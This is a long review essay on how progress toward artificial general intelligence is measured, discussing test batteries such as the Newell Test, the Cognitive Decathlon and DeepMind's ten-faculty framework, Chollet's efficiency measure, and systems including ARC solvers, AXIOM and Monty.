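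Voss and Jovanović list abilities that AGI requires, such as forming new concepts, learning sequences of actions and unlearning mistakes. An early system that fails a law exam could still show that it had acquired a new concept from a few examples. A low exam score is therefore a poor excuse for showing no progress on the abilities that the project considers essential. Voss and Jovanović also suggest judging whether a piece of AI work is a clearly identified step in a detailed plan for AGI. That can show that a team is aiming at AGI, but the plan may still be bad.

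In the discussion of Goertzel and Wigmore's essay, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore said he would also want a system that passed the coffee test to have a developmental history, a record of how it had learned progressively harder skills up to and including making coffee. Such a record would help distinguish abilities the system had learned from those its programmers had supplied. He admitted that the proposal was a gut feeling and that he could do little to make it more rigorous.

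Goertzel called the approach sensible but pointed out that a developer could fake the history by programming the complete skill at the start and having the system reveal it gradually, as if it were developing like a child. Faking would be harder if outsiders chose the lessons and their order. A robot with a hidden coffee-making program, for example, could not easily fake learning a card game that its examiners had just invented. Even if the skill wasn't preprogrammed, the history could mislead if programmers repaired the system between lessons without disclosing it.

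Loosemore was otherwise sympathetic to the synergy argument, but thought the problem went deeper. A small improvement in behaviour might require a huge change in the mechanisms, so a team could spend years adjusting a system that no small change would improve. He hoped to avoid this by staying close to the design of the human mind, because he believed evolution had found a range of designs in which small changes lead to small improvements. If he is right, at least one route to general intelligence has useful intermediate stages, since our ancestors had to survive with the brains they had. Other designs may produce nothing useful until they are finished, but their developers can't assume that this is true of every design.

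### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Many successful scientific theories also had weak results at first. The philosopher Imre Lakatos developed an account of when scientists may reasonably persist with a theory despite such results. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he said that scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of central ideas that they defend and a protective belt of secondary assumptions that they change when predictions fail. A failed prediction therefore doesn't end a programme. When a planet strayed from its calculated path, for example, astronomers could keep Newton's laws and look for an unknown planet.

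Lakatos calls a programme progressive if it successfully predicts new and surprising facts. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared after both men had died. In a degenerating programme, people alter the theory only to accommodate known facts.

For an AGI project based on synergy, the hard core might be that certain kinds of memory and learning produce general intelligence when they work together. The protective belt would include the exact components and how they communicate. Suppose the eight-component system disappoints and its developers decide that it also needs an attention mechanism. The change is progressive if it leads them to predict a new result, such as a large gain from combining attention and planning, and the gain appears. If the change only explains the disappointment, and the developers respond to the next one by deciding that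 another component is missing, the project is degenerating.

Goertzel's prediction of a late jump is partly testable, because smooth improvement from the start would count against it. But poor results can't refute it, since he did not specify how complete a system must be before the jump. Developers can respond to each poor result by raising their estimate of how many components are still missing.

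Cooper argued in *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures* (2007) that an architecture can develop scientifically even if no experiment could directly refute it, provided its developers broadly follow Lakatos's principles. He proposed judging an architecture by its heuristic power, or roughly how well its central ideas guide further development. Newell had defended Soar in similar terms. But Cooper had examined the histories of Soar and ACT-R in *Cognitive architectures as Lakatosian research programmes* (2006) and found that both were only broadly Lakatosian. Some theoretical changes to each would count as pseudo-scientific under Lakatos's criteria, though ACT-R had fewer of them than Soar.

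It can be hard to tell whether an architecture is progressing. In *Computational and Explanatory Power of Cognitive Architectures*, Schultheis reviewed 35 papers from 2007 and 2008 that presented ACT-R models. ACT-R's core ideas, such as the distinction between facts and rules, had survived since 1976, but 17 of the papers considerably changed its protective belt (the auxiliary assumptions around that core), for example by adding modules. Some papers still used older versions of the architecture, and researchers rarely rebuilt old models in the new version to check that they still worked. Because the 35 models were built on different assumptions, their successes do not show that a single architecture can explain everything they modeled.

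Schultheis also built an ACT-R model that simulates a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can in principle carry out any computation. He considers this flexibility a weakness in ACT-R as a theory of human cognition, because it lets modellers reproduce behaviour that people never show. The same flexibility may be an advantage in an AGI project that doesn't aim to model people.

Lakatos said that young research programmes may need decades and deserve lenient treatment, and that it is not dishonest to stick with a degenerating programme and try to revive it. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) notes that his approach allows no fixed time scale for progress, and that the state of a programme becomes fully clear only in hindsight. Funders therefore have no rule for when to stop, and missed deadlines need separate treatment. But Lakatos also thought that honesty required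 a public record, so his leniency does not extend to a project that asks for decades of patience while keeping its failed predictions private.

### The example of language models

In 2011, AGI researchers had no example of a broad system whose abilities grew in steps that outsiders could measure. Large language models have since provided one. Successive versions have improved on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, including tests written by people who had no part in building the models.

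The progress of large language models is evidence against any general rule that systems on the way to AGI must score badly, and against tricky synergy as a claim about every possible design. One model can answer questions about an unfamiliar story, which was one of Goertzel and Wigmore's example tests, and also write a working program. Breadth is already an advantage on many tests, even though no system can do everything that people can.

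Voss and Jovanović would reply that language models are not early AGI. They argue that such models acquire almost all their knowledge before use rather than through experience, and that minor enhancements are extremely unlikely to turn them into AGI. They may be right, but if they discount a language model's high scores because it lacks an essential ability, and their own kind of system's low scores because it is early, they need to specify some other result that would count as evidence.

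The history of language models, however, does not refute the synergy hypothesis for hand-designed systems. Early language models were complete networks, usually smaller or less thoroughly trained than later ones, so their performance gives no direct information about what happens when six components of a ten-component design have to work without the other four.

A project whose architecture has ten components could build crude versions of all ten and improve them together, instead of perfecting six and leaving four for later. If synergy depends mainly on having every part present, its effects should start to appear early. They might not, because crude components may work together badly, but the developers would find this out sooner.

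Language models also make it harder for a hand-designed project to earn credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that a prediction is novel, in Lakatos's sense, only if rival programmes do not also make it. Answering questions about a children's story would have been impressive for OpenCog in 2011 but would be much less so now. Voss and Jovanović note that neural networks can lose old skills while learning new ones, which suggests a more promising target. An architecture that learned for months without such losses would have a strong result if language models still could not do the same.

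## Test batteries designed for whole architectures

An architecture that learned for months without forgetting might still be unable to plan or hold a conversation, so researchers have proposed batteries, sets of tests meant to cover everything a general intelligence should be able to do.

The idea goes back to *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell's 1973 commentary on the papers at a psychology symposium. He admired the individual experiments but complained that psychologists studied the mind one small question at a time, which left half of him "half distressed and half confused". They would discover a phenomenon, run follow-up experiments on it, and frame the explanation as a choice between two opposites, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. One of his remedies was to build a single program for many tasks, according to a 2015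 Mind Hacks blog post of the same title. This led to Soar, which he worked on until his death in 1992.

Theories built from separate experiments may also be impossible to combine. Newell later complained that nobody who proposed a limit on short-term memory had shown that a person with that limit could function intelligently. A theory might correctly predict which words people forget from a list but also imply that people couldn't follow a story.

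Another reason for an AGI project to avoid single-task tests is that a narrow program can often win any one of them. In 1992 the AI researcher Steven Vere proposed a "Cognitive Decathlon", in which systems would earn a cumulative score over many events. They would compete only against other well-rounded systems, so they wouldn't have to beat the specialist in each event. Vere thought architectures needed this protection because researchers in every subfield, like killer bees defending a hive, attacked any architecture that entered their territory.

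### The Newell Test

In 2003 Anderson and Lebiere turned two lists by Newell into the Newell Test, a set of twelve criteria for a theory of the mind. The first nine cover what a mind must be able to do, and the last three cover how it develops, how it evolved and how the brain carries it out. Anderson and Lebiere applied the criteria to ACT-R and to classical connectionism, which explains thinking by networks of simple connected units and is an ancestor of today's trained networks.

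| Criterion | Suggested measure | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Can it compute anything computable, with lapses? | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | Can it respond as fast as people? | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Would its behaviour work in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | How does more knowledge affect performance? | Worse | Mixed |
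| Dynamic behaviour | Can its agents cope with a changing environment? | Mixed | Better |
| Knowledge integration | Can it make everyday inferences and analogies? | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Is it ready for a language proficiency test? | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Can it explain what conscious phenomena are for? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Can it produce the varieties of human learning? | Better | Better |
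| Development | Can it account for how abilities develop? | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Does it relate to evolution and other species? | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Do its components map onto the brain? | Best | Worse |

For natural language, Anderson and Lebiere suggested having a system read a passage and answer questions about it, but they tested no systems and based the grades on their own judgement of published work.

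The grades also can't be compared across a row. Anderson and Lebiere originally gave letter grades to ACT-R alone. When reviewers persuaded them to include a rival, they decided that nobody would trust them to grade their own theory against someone else's, so they instead ranked each theory's record on one criterion against its record on the others. Every theory receives one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". Connectionism's "better" for language therefore means that language was one of its stronger areas, which could be true even if ACT-R handled language well.

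This scheme cannot show overall progress. If ACT-R improved equally on all twelve criteria, its grades would stay the same, and if its grade for language rose from "worse" to "better", another grade would have to fall. Anderson and Lebiere wanted the test to show where a theory needed more work, and they thought it premature to declare any theory a success or a failure.

Ranking left some of the problems of grading one's own theory, because Anderson and Lebiere still chose the measures and the version of the rival theory. The philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón objected that classical connectionism was a straw man and that newer kinds of network would have done better. Paul Verschure then graded his own robot-control architecture, DAC, ignoring the quotas and awarding it three "bests", five "betters" and no "worst". He also proposed an extra criterion, that a system should acquire its knowledge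 through its own learning. DAC met this criterion and ACT-R did not, so Verschure had an interest in proposing it, but it was a good criterion because it directly addresses the problem of programmed content. Anderson and Lebiere agreed that this was where ACT-R compared worst with connectionism.

The first criterion has a different weakness, because any ordinary programming language would pass it. The psychologist Richard Young suggested asking what an architecture does easily. He called a model compliant if the programmer's additions mostly let the architecture behave as it tends to. A compliant model's success is largely due to the architecture, but if a model forces the architecture to behave in a certain way, the programmer deserves the credit. Anderson and Lebiere called this a better version of their criterion, though Young had not explained how to measure compliance.

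A broad set of criteria can improve a design. Anderson and Lebiere report that extending ACT-R to changing environments first meant importing parts for perception and movement, largely from EPIC. They then had to redesign the goal and memory buffers to work the same way as these parts. Applying ACT-R to more language tasks had so far changed the architecture very little, so a team that tested only on language might never have discovered the problem with the buffers.

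### The decathlon that never took place

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) came close to turning Vere's idea into a real contest. Its Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures programme (BICA) paid teams to design architectures based on human psychology and the brain. Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007) reported that the five-year programme had entered its second phase, in which DARPA wanted teams to build and test models based on the first year's designs. DARPA had not announced a competition, but documents from the first phase referred to a challenge stage.

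Shane Mueller, a psychologist working for a contractor, described a Cognitive Decathlon for these systems. In *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?*, Mueller argued that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, had become a philosopher's debate or a publicity stunt. He wanted a usable version for agents with bodies, consisting of behavioural tasks that existing methods might master within about five years. People could take the same tests to provide a human baseline.

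In *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, Simpson and Twardy compared the plan with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which divides human intelligence into broad and narrow abilities based on how people's test scores correlate. They suggested extra tests to fill the gaps they found. They argued that the model would help the battery cover the key parts of cognition, and that narrower tests would make it easier to diagnose why an agent failed.

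The programme was supposed to supply the architectures for testing, but it ended before anyone could put the test specification into practice. Mueller (2010) wrote that the cancellation was sad "and perhaps inevitably" so, but did not give a reason. The cancellation is therefore not evidence that the architectures would have failed the tests or that the tests were bad. Mueller later programmed part of the battery in free software for psychology experiments, as *A Partial Implementation of the BICA Cognitive Decathlon* describes.

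A funder can avoid this outcome by preparing a small version of the battery before the architectures are ready. Even very low scores from the first year would have given later teams a baseline.

### Milestones from infancy to adulthood

In October 2009 a group of AGI researchers, including Goertzel, met in Knoxville, Tennessee, to agree on a roadmap. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) describe the result in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They borrowed a practical goal from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wanted educable systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do for pay.

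The roadmap adapted twelve requirements from a list by Laird and Wray. Their first requirement was a fixed structure for all tasks. The roadmap instead requires that the agent take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it. The architecture may change as the agent develops, provided the agent makes the changes itself. An evaluator could check this from a log of programmers' work, without knowing much about the design.

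The group found it harder to draw the map, because a roadmap normally leads from a known starting point to an agreed destination. They had neither, since their approaches assumed different initial states. They settled on human development from birth to adulthood as the basis for the map. One axis follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages, from an infant's grasping and crawling to an adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised what children learn from other people and their culture.

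Before the meeting, participants had submitted scenarios for testing AGI, such as the coffee test and learning an unfamiliar video game, and the paper presents seven as milestones. The group placed the milestones according to the level of human development they seemed to need, but set no route between them. This let researchers with incompatible designs support the same roadmap. It also means a project can't be late or off course, because the roadmap doesn't specify which milestone should come next.

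The order in which children develop abilities may also not apply to machines. Adams and colleagues note that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but lacked the common sense of a five-year-old. Reaching a late milestone therefore doesn't show that a machine has passed the earlier ones. Laird and Wray had also warned that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the rest without losing abilities it already has. The roadmap left this problem to individual projects.

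A European research network reached a different conclusion in the same year. Gomila and Müller (2012), in *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, rejected competitions as a measure of progress because entrants can win with tricks designed for the test. They preferred to make conditions steadily more demanding, for example by varying the lighting, distances and time limits, or by moving from simulation to the real world. This approach would give a half-finished system a score to improve, and it doesn't depend on the order in which children learn. But they could not yet offer clear milestones for the flexible use of knowledge, which is part of their definition of a cognitive system.

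### A chart of capabilities

DARPA had also paid for a way to judge architectures without running them. *Framework for Assessing AI Systems' Cognitive Architectures* (Rolfe and Haugh, 2018) summarises work that began in 2004 at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the US government. According to their original report, *Integrated Cognition*, DARPA wanted a framework, a "qualitative technical assessment" of selected architectures, and an example design.

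The framework is a chart with six axes: learning strategies, reasoning mechanisms, reasoning domains, levels of knowledge, levels of mind, and the ways a system unifies its activity. The axis for levels of mind, for instance, runs from instinct to self-consciousness. A system needs every capability on the chart to reach human level. Rolfe and Haugh assessed 15 architectures and published the charts for Soar and ACT-R side by side. They marked each capability as part of the core architecture, as demonstrated with an extension, or as possible with further investment.

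These marks are useful because they distinguish the architecture's own capabilities from those added for an application, which Kotseruba and Tsotsos often could not do. The judges also came from outside the projects. But a mark for a capability doesn't show how good the system is at it, and a mark of "possible given further investment" is a forecast.

IDA's example design has 61 functional packages, which together cover everything on the chart. McDermott's warning about flattering names applies to every one of them. The chart is a reasonable way to find out what an architecture's designers have left out, but a design can cover all of it on paper before anyone knows whether the parts work.

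### Ten faculties and a human baseline

The most detailed recent proposal, Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several faculties at once.

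For each faculty, evaluators would give the system a range of held-out tasks that target that faculty as narrowly as possible. A third party would audit the tasks and the results. A large sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The evaluators would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. If it scores higher on memory than 620 out of 1,000 people, it is at the 62nd percentile for memory.

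The result is a profile of ten percentiles. Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the human median on any faculty to struggle with some real-world tasks, and one above the median on all ten to do well in many. Fewer than half of people would meet the second standard. If scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would meet it, but the true share would be larger because scores tend to rise together. A system that fails to meet it might be no more uneven than an ordinary person.

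Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with three hypothetical systems, so the framework has not yet been shown to distinguish between real ones. Good tests are also scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. The shortage of learning tests is especially a problem for hand-designed projects such as Aigo and NARS, whose developers consider learning their main advantage.

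### GPT-6 Astra and the existing tests

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Nvidia head Jensen Huang both said they thought AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The society, which is linked to the annual AGI conference, therefore compared Astra's published results with the tests researchers had proposed over the years.

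Astra has strong results on many of the newer benchmarks. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 72.6% on a test of using a computer. It also did well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar environments. But nobody had directly tested Astra on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers cannot explain.

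The society also does not credit Astra with a proposed proof for a famous problem about fluid flow, because a different OpenAI model produced it and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The society points out that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them.

Cognitive architectures would struggle to meet the same rule. ACT-R's grades in the Newell Test were based on separate models that drove a car, controlled aircraft and learned the past tense. Anderson and Lebiere criticised connectionist models for handling only one task each, and said the essence of flexibility was one system producing very different behaviours. Their own evidence showed that one architecture could support many separate models, but not that one agent could do all the tasks.

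### Entering a hand-designed system

Burnell and colleagues measure what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it works, so a Soar or OpenCog agent could in principle take the same tests as Astra. The project would first have to choose one agent, install all its knowledge and then make no further changes. Many ACT-R models could not attempt any of the tests, because their programmers wrote each model for a single task and could not prepare it for tasks they had not seen. This inability would count against a project only if it claimed to be building AGI.

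Limited language causes more trouble, because even tests of memory or attention come with written instructions. An agent that understands only restricted English might fail before the memory test began. Someone outside the project could translate the instructions into a form the agent accepts, but would have to avoid supplying a method as well. The translator could tell the agent to remember ten words, for example, but not give it a rule for grouping them. The agent would still receive a low score for language, but the evaluators could test its memory. If the project attached a language model to read the instructions, the score would depend partly on that model.

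Evaluators can treat a missing sense in a similar way. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, as blind people show. Suppose an agent cannot see and instead receives a list of the objects in a room and their positions. The human baseline should then come from people working from the same list, since people looking at a photograph would be doing a different task. The evaluators should record vision as untested or absent, and shouldn't credit the agent with recognising objects that somebody else had already named.

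The AGI Society's comparison would be harder to adapt because most hand-designed systems would have blanks for advanced mathematics, computer use and professional work. A reader couldn't tell from a blank whether the system had failed or its developers had never tried. Some older proposals fit better. The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, places an agent in automatically generated interactive environments and allows for agents of very different ability and speed, so an agent with little language could at least begin it.

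### Why human scores may mislead

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of intelligence, and Adams and colleagues explain that a person's performance in different areas does tend to be somewhat correlated. Batteries based on psychology rely on this correlation, which allows a short test to predict abilities it doesn't measure.

Suppose that, among people, the correlation between a memory test and a reasoning test is 0.5. For someone who scores two standard deviations above average on memory, the best simple prediction is 0.5 × 2, or one standard deviation above average, on reasoning. This prediction doesn't apply to a program that gets a perfect memory score by storing every item in a file. People don't remember that way, so a correlation measured in people can't show whether the program reasons well or at all.

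Simpson and Twardy could reply that they use the human model mainly to choose what to test. If a battery measures memory and reasoning separately, its users don't need to predict one from the other. This answers part of the objection, but each test still samples only some problems, and a reasoning score is meant to indicate how the system would reason about others. Burnell and colleagues admit that researchers have not yet established how each faculty relates to real-world performance. They recommend varying the tasks and formats, and testing any system separately in the job it will do.

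Researchers could measure the correlations across machines, but they would need results from many different systems. There are plenty of language models to compare but very few finished agents built on Soar, OpenCog or NARS. A pattern found in language models might not hold for an agent with a separate memory and planner.

### What a total score can hide

A battery may also measure a missing faculty correctly and then lose it in the total. Suppose ten faculties have equal weight and scores run from 0 to 100. These scores are invented:

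| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 5 | 70 |
| Each of the other nine faculties | 95 | 70 |
| Average | 86 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 71 | 70 |
| Lowest score | 5 | 70 |

System C has a much higher average than D, although it can hardly learn. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, penalises very low scores more heavily, but it still puts C slightly ahead. Changing the weights would hide a different weakness. If learning counted for half the total, C would score 50 and D 70, but a system that learned superbly and couldn't reason at all might then beat both.

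A pass mark can also hide which abilities a system lacks. Gary Marcus, a critic of claims for current AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Two systems could both pass with as few as six tasks in common. Allowing two failures is sensible if a task may be badly designed, but it is a mistake if both failures have the same cause, such as an inability to learn.

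Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting a profile, and Anderson and Lebiere never added up their grades. Vere's case for a cumulative score is still reasonable if the aim is to rank well-rounded systems, since a contest needs a way to choose a winner. A total can also show progress that the lowest score misses. If System C had risen from 40 to 95 on the other nine faculties, that would have been a considerable achievement, but its lowest score would have stayed at 5.

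## Measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks

A system like C, which scores 95 on nine faculties and 5 on learning, most likely got its skills from its programmers or from a very long period of training. François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill of this kind is no sign of intelligence, because developers who know a task in advance can give a system as much skill at it as they like through unlimited built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the test differed from its training.

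### Chollet's formula

In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to the system's intelligence. The full formula averages this over a chosen range of tasks, weights each task by how much people value it, and allows for the different courses of training a system might receive.

Chollet measures everything except skill as amounts of information. He starts from the shortest computer program that could do the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system's initial state supplies. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, divided by the program's length. A repeated lesson adds to experience only if the system has not yet absorbed it.

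Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that the system's initial state and the simplest perfect solution to the training examples do not explain. Chollet's prose describes it as the share they explain, but his equation gives the remainder. He illustrates the idea with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but this mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

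In a hypothetical example, the shortest program that plays a new card game well is 1,000 bits long, and two systems both learn to play at the required level.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 0.25 | 1.0 |

X's programmers built in 600 bits of the information it needed, and training supplied another 200. Y started with 100 bits and got 400 from training. They play equally well, but Y's result is four times X's. Built-in knowledge lowers the result in two ways, because it adds to the priors and leaves less for the system to work out. If X's programmers had written the whole program, the difficulty and the result would both be zero, however well X played.

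### Knowledge that programmers build in

The formula fits the distinction between an architecture and its contents. Chollet thinks evaluators should control for built-in knowledge about the world, but he regards built-in ways of learning as part of intelligence. Soar's chunking would count as a way of learning, and a rule about delivery vans would count as knowledge. The formula penalizes irrelevant knowledge very little, so Cyc's huge store of facts would barely lower its result on a card game. In principle, the formula also accounts for the hidden help AM got from Lisp, because AM's initial state was only a small edit away from the concept of number.

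Anyone who agrees with Anderson that intelligence depends largely on knowledge will find this too severe. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. Chollet himself doesn't claim to have found the only correct definition. Still, appealing to a system's existing knowledge is a weak defence for an AGI project, because the system is supposed to handle tasks that nobody prepared it for.

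A more serious problem is that nobody can calculate the terms. No general procedure finds the shortest program for a task, and the length depends somewhat on the programming language. Even a rough estimate for System B, the van planner with 6,000 older rules, would require deciding how much information about delivery routes those rules contain.

Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, and listing that knowledge explicitly. Evaluators can then fix a level of skill and compare how much experience each system needs to reach it, much as Laird and his co-authors suggested.

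### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier tried to define intelligence for any agent whatsoever. Their formula, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is bounded. V is the total reward the agent is expected to collect in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 12 bits has a quarter of that weight.

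The formula does not account for how an agent acquired its ability, so an agent that programmers had equipped with every answer would score the same as one that had learned the answers, if both collected the same rewards. Chollet also rejects a single absolute scale for all minds, and would test machines on the kinds of tasks that people can learn.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but not justifying the weights by Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. Under these weights, success in a hospital would add almost nothing to the total, even for a project that wants its robot to work there, because a hospital takes a very long program to describe. The measure is also hard to turn into a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*,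 explain that it is only asymptotically computable, which means that a calculation can approach the true value but never finish.

### ARC-AGI-2 and AlexNot

Chollet built his recommendations into a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. It assumes only a few kinds of knowledge that he thinks people have at or soon after birth, such as that objects persist, that agents have goals, and how to count small numbers and recognise basic shapes. The tasks involve no language, and he kept some private so that developers couldn't program the answers in advance.

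In ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule has turned the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. In an invented example, a key in one corner pairs each number of holes with a colour, and the solver must recolour every shape according to how many holes it has. A solver that treated the key as just another pattern would fail. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 technical report* lists this kind of symbolic interpretation among the things that people find easy and AI systems found hard.

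*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. AlexNot looks for a short program that turns the first grid in each example into the second with as few errors as possible. It alters promising programs, keeps the better ones and repeats, while hand-written pattern-matchers based on the same core knowledge suggest where to search. People can read every program it finds. Chollet sketched a similar solver in 2019 but doubted that picking the simplest program that fitted the examples would be enough.

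AlexNot is a method for finding programs that explain data, and it is inspired by Global Workspace Theory, a theory of consciousness. It isn't a full cognitive architecture because it doesn't perceive a changing world or manage goals over time.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set, the equivalent of 16 of the 120 tasks. Each task took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger call this score "on par with" the top three private-set scores in the 2025 competition. ARC Prize lists those scores as 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, so AlexNot matched only the third-placed entry, though *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes that entry as a heavily engineered system that kept training its network during the test. ARC Prize puts the cost of the 2025 entries at $0.20 per task, more than 5,000 times AlexNot's.

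The test sets differ too. ARC Prize tried to make the public and private sets equally difficult, but a developer can study the public tasks while building a solver. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* reports that another structured solver scored 13.5% on the first ARC test's training tasks and 3.5% on its evaluation tasks. Harder tasks may explain part of the gap, but the gap is a good reason to want a hidden-set score for AlexNot on its own.

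Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025. The combination scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of Kaggle, the site that hosts the competition. That is 7.5 points above NVARC's winning score, but the difference isn't necessarily due to AlexNot, because Kaggle's leaderboards usually show results on different hidden tasks from those that decide the final ranking. Measuring AlexNot's contribution would require running NVARC alone on the same tasks, with the same time and hardware. Still, AlexNot could plausibly improve the score if it solves tasks that NVARC misses.

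AlexNot's score compares less well with those of small networks than its price suggests. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a specialised network with 75 million weights that scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Eight such networks working together scored about 22%. The developers trained the network only on ARC data, so it lacked the general knowledge of a large language model, but they built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into its design, which is a form of prior knowledge.

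Frontier language models are far ahead of all these systems. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than 90% on ARC-AGI-2 at a negligible cost per task. ARC Prize normally tests commercial models on a semi-private set, so this score and AlexNot's 13.33% aren't strictly comparable, but no plausible difference between the sets would explain so large a gap. AlexNot may still be much cheaper. Even at one cent per task, GPT-5.6 Sol would cost nearly 300 times as much.

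The scores and prices don't show which system is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. GPT-5.6 Sol was trained on an enormous amount of text before it was given any test puzzles, while AlexNot started with pattern-matchers that people had written for this kind of puzzle. The price per task also leaves out the cost of creating each system. For AlexNot, that includes using Anthropic's Claude models to help with code and research, although the finished solver doesn't run a language model.

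### AXIOM and its ten games

AXIOM, from the company VERSES, aims to learn a simple video game from very little play, which is a different kind of efficiency from solving fixed puzzles with few resources. It groups the pixels in each frame into objects and sorts the objects into types. It then matches each object's movement to one of a set of patterns, such as falling or bouncing, and learns how nearby objects affect one another. When its existing types and patterns don't fit what happens, it adds new ones, and it periodically merges redundant ones.

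*AXIOM* (2025) reports tests on ten games, each limited to 10,000 steps of play. Within that limit, AXIOM outperformed popular deep reinforcement learning systems, which train neural networks from rewards. VERSES's researchers also changed features of the games, such as the objects' colours and shapes, and report that AXIOM adapted well. The training code is public.

The comparison is more informative about sample efficiency than about intelligence in Chollet's sense, because AXIOM and its rivals started with different knowledge. AXIOM's design assumes that the world consists of objects that mostly move smoothly and rarely interact. The researchers wrote the games themselves, using single-coloured objects that move in that way. Networks that have to discover from pixels that objects exist will need more practice. Building in these assumptions is reasonable because similar ones hold in much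 of the real world, but the ten games couldn't show how AXIOM performs when the assumptions fail.

One of the paper's ablations shows how hand-tuning can raise a system's scores. AXIOM normally learns how close two objects must be before they affect each other. When the researchers set that distance by hand instead, the system earned more reward in most of the games, but only with the right setting, which someone had to find for each game. Someone who saw only the scores would have taken the less general system for the better one.

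AXIOM isn't a full cognitive architecture either. It uses the same processes for seeing, predicting and acting in every game, but it has no language and cannot reason about anything outside the game. Its developers acknowledge that they have not yet tested it on the complicated control tasks common in reinforcement learning.

### Monty and household objects

The Thousand Brains Project has wider ambitions for Monty, the first system based on its theory of the brain. According to the theory, the cortex consists of many similar units, each of which learns complete models of objects through movement. Monty imitates these units with learning modules. A sensor sees only a small patch of an object at a time, such as part of a mug's handle. As the sensor moves, a module records what the sensor detects at each position in a three-dimensional map. To recognise an object later, the module compares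 new observations with its maps and narrows down the object's identity and orientation. Several modules can share their conclusions by voting.

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty on a standard collection of household objects. They report that it recognised objects in positions it hadn't seen in training, coped with noise and detected symmetries. Monty could also learn new objects one after another, because learning each one changes only a small part of its stored models. They consider that it compares favourably with current deep learning in learning speed, retention and computing needs. The code for Monty and the experiments is public, so others can check these results.

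Learning objects in sequence is a modest version of the result that Voss and Jovanović think neural networks will struggle to match. Retaining a set of mugs and tools is much easier than retaining months of varied skills, and a system that stores a separate map for each object can add new maps without overwriting old ones.

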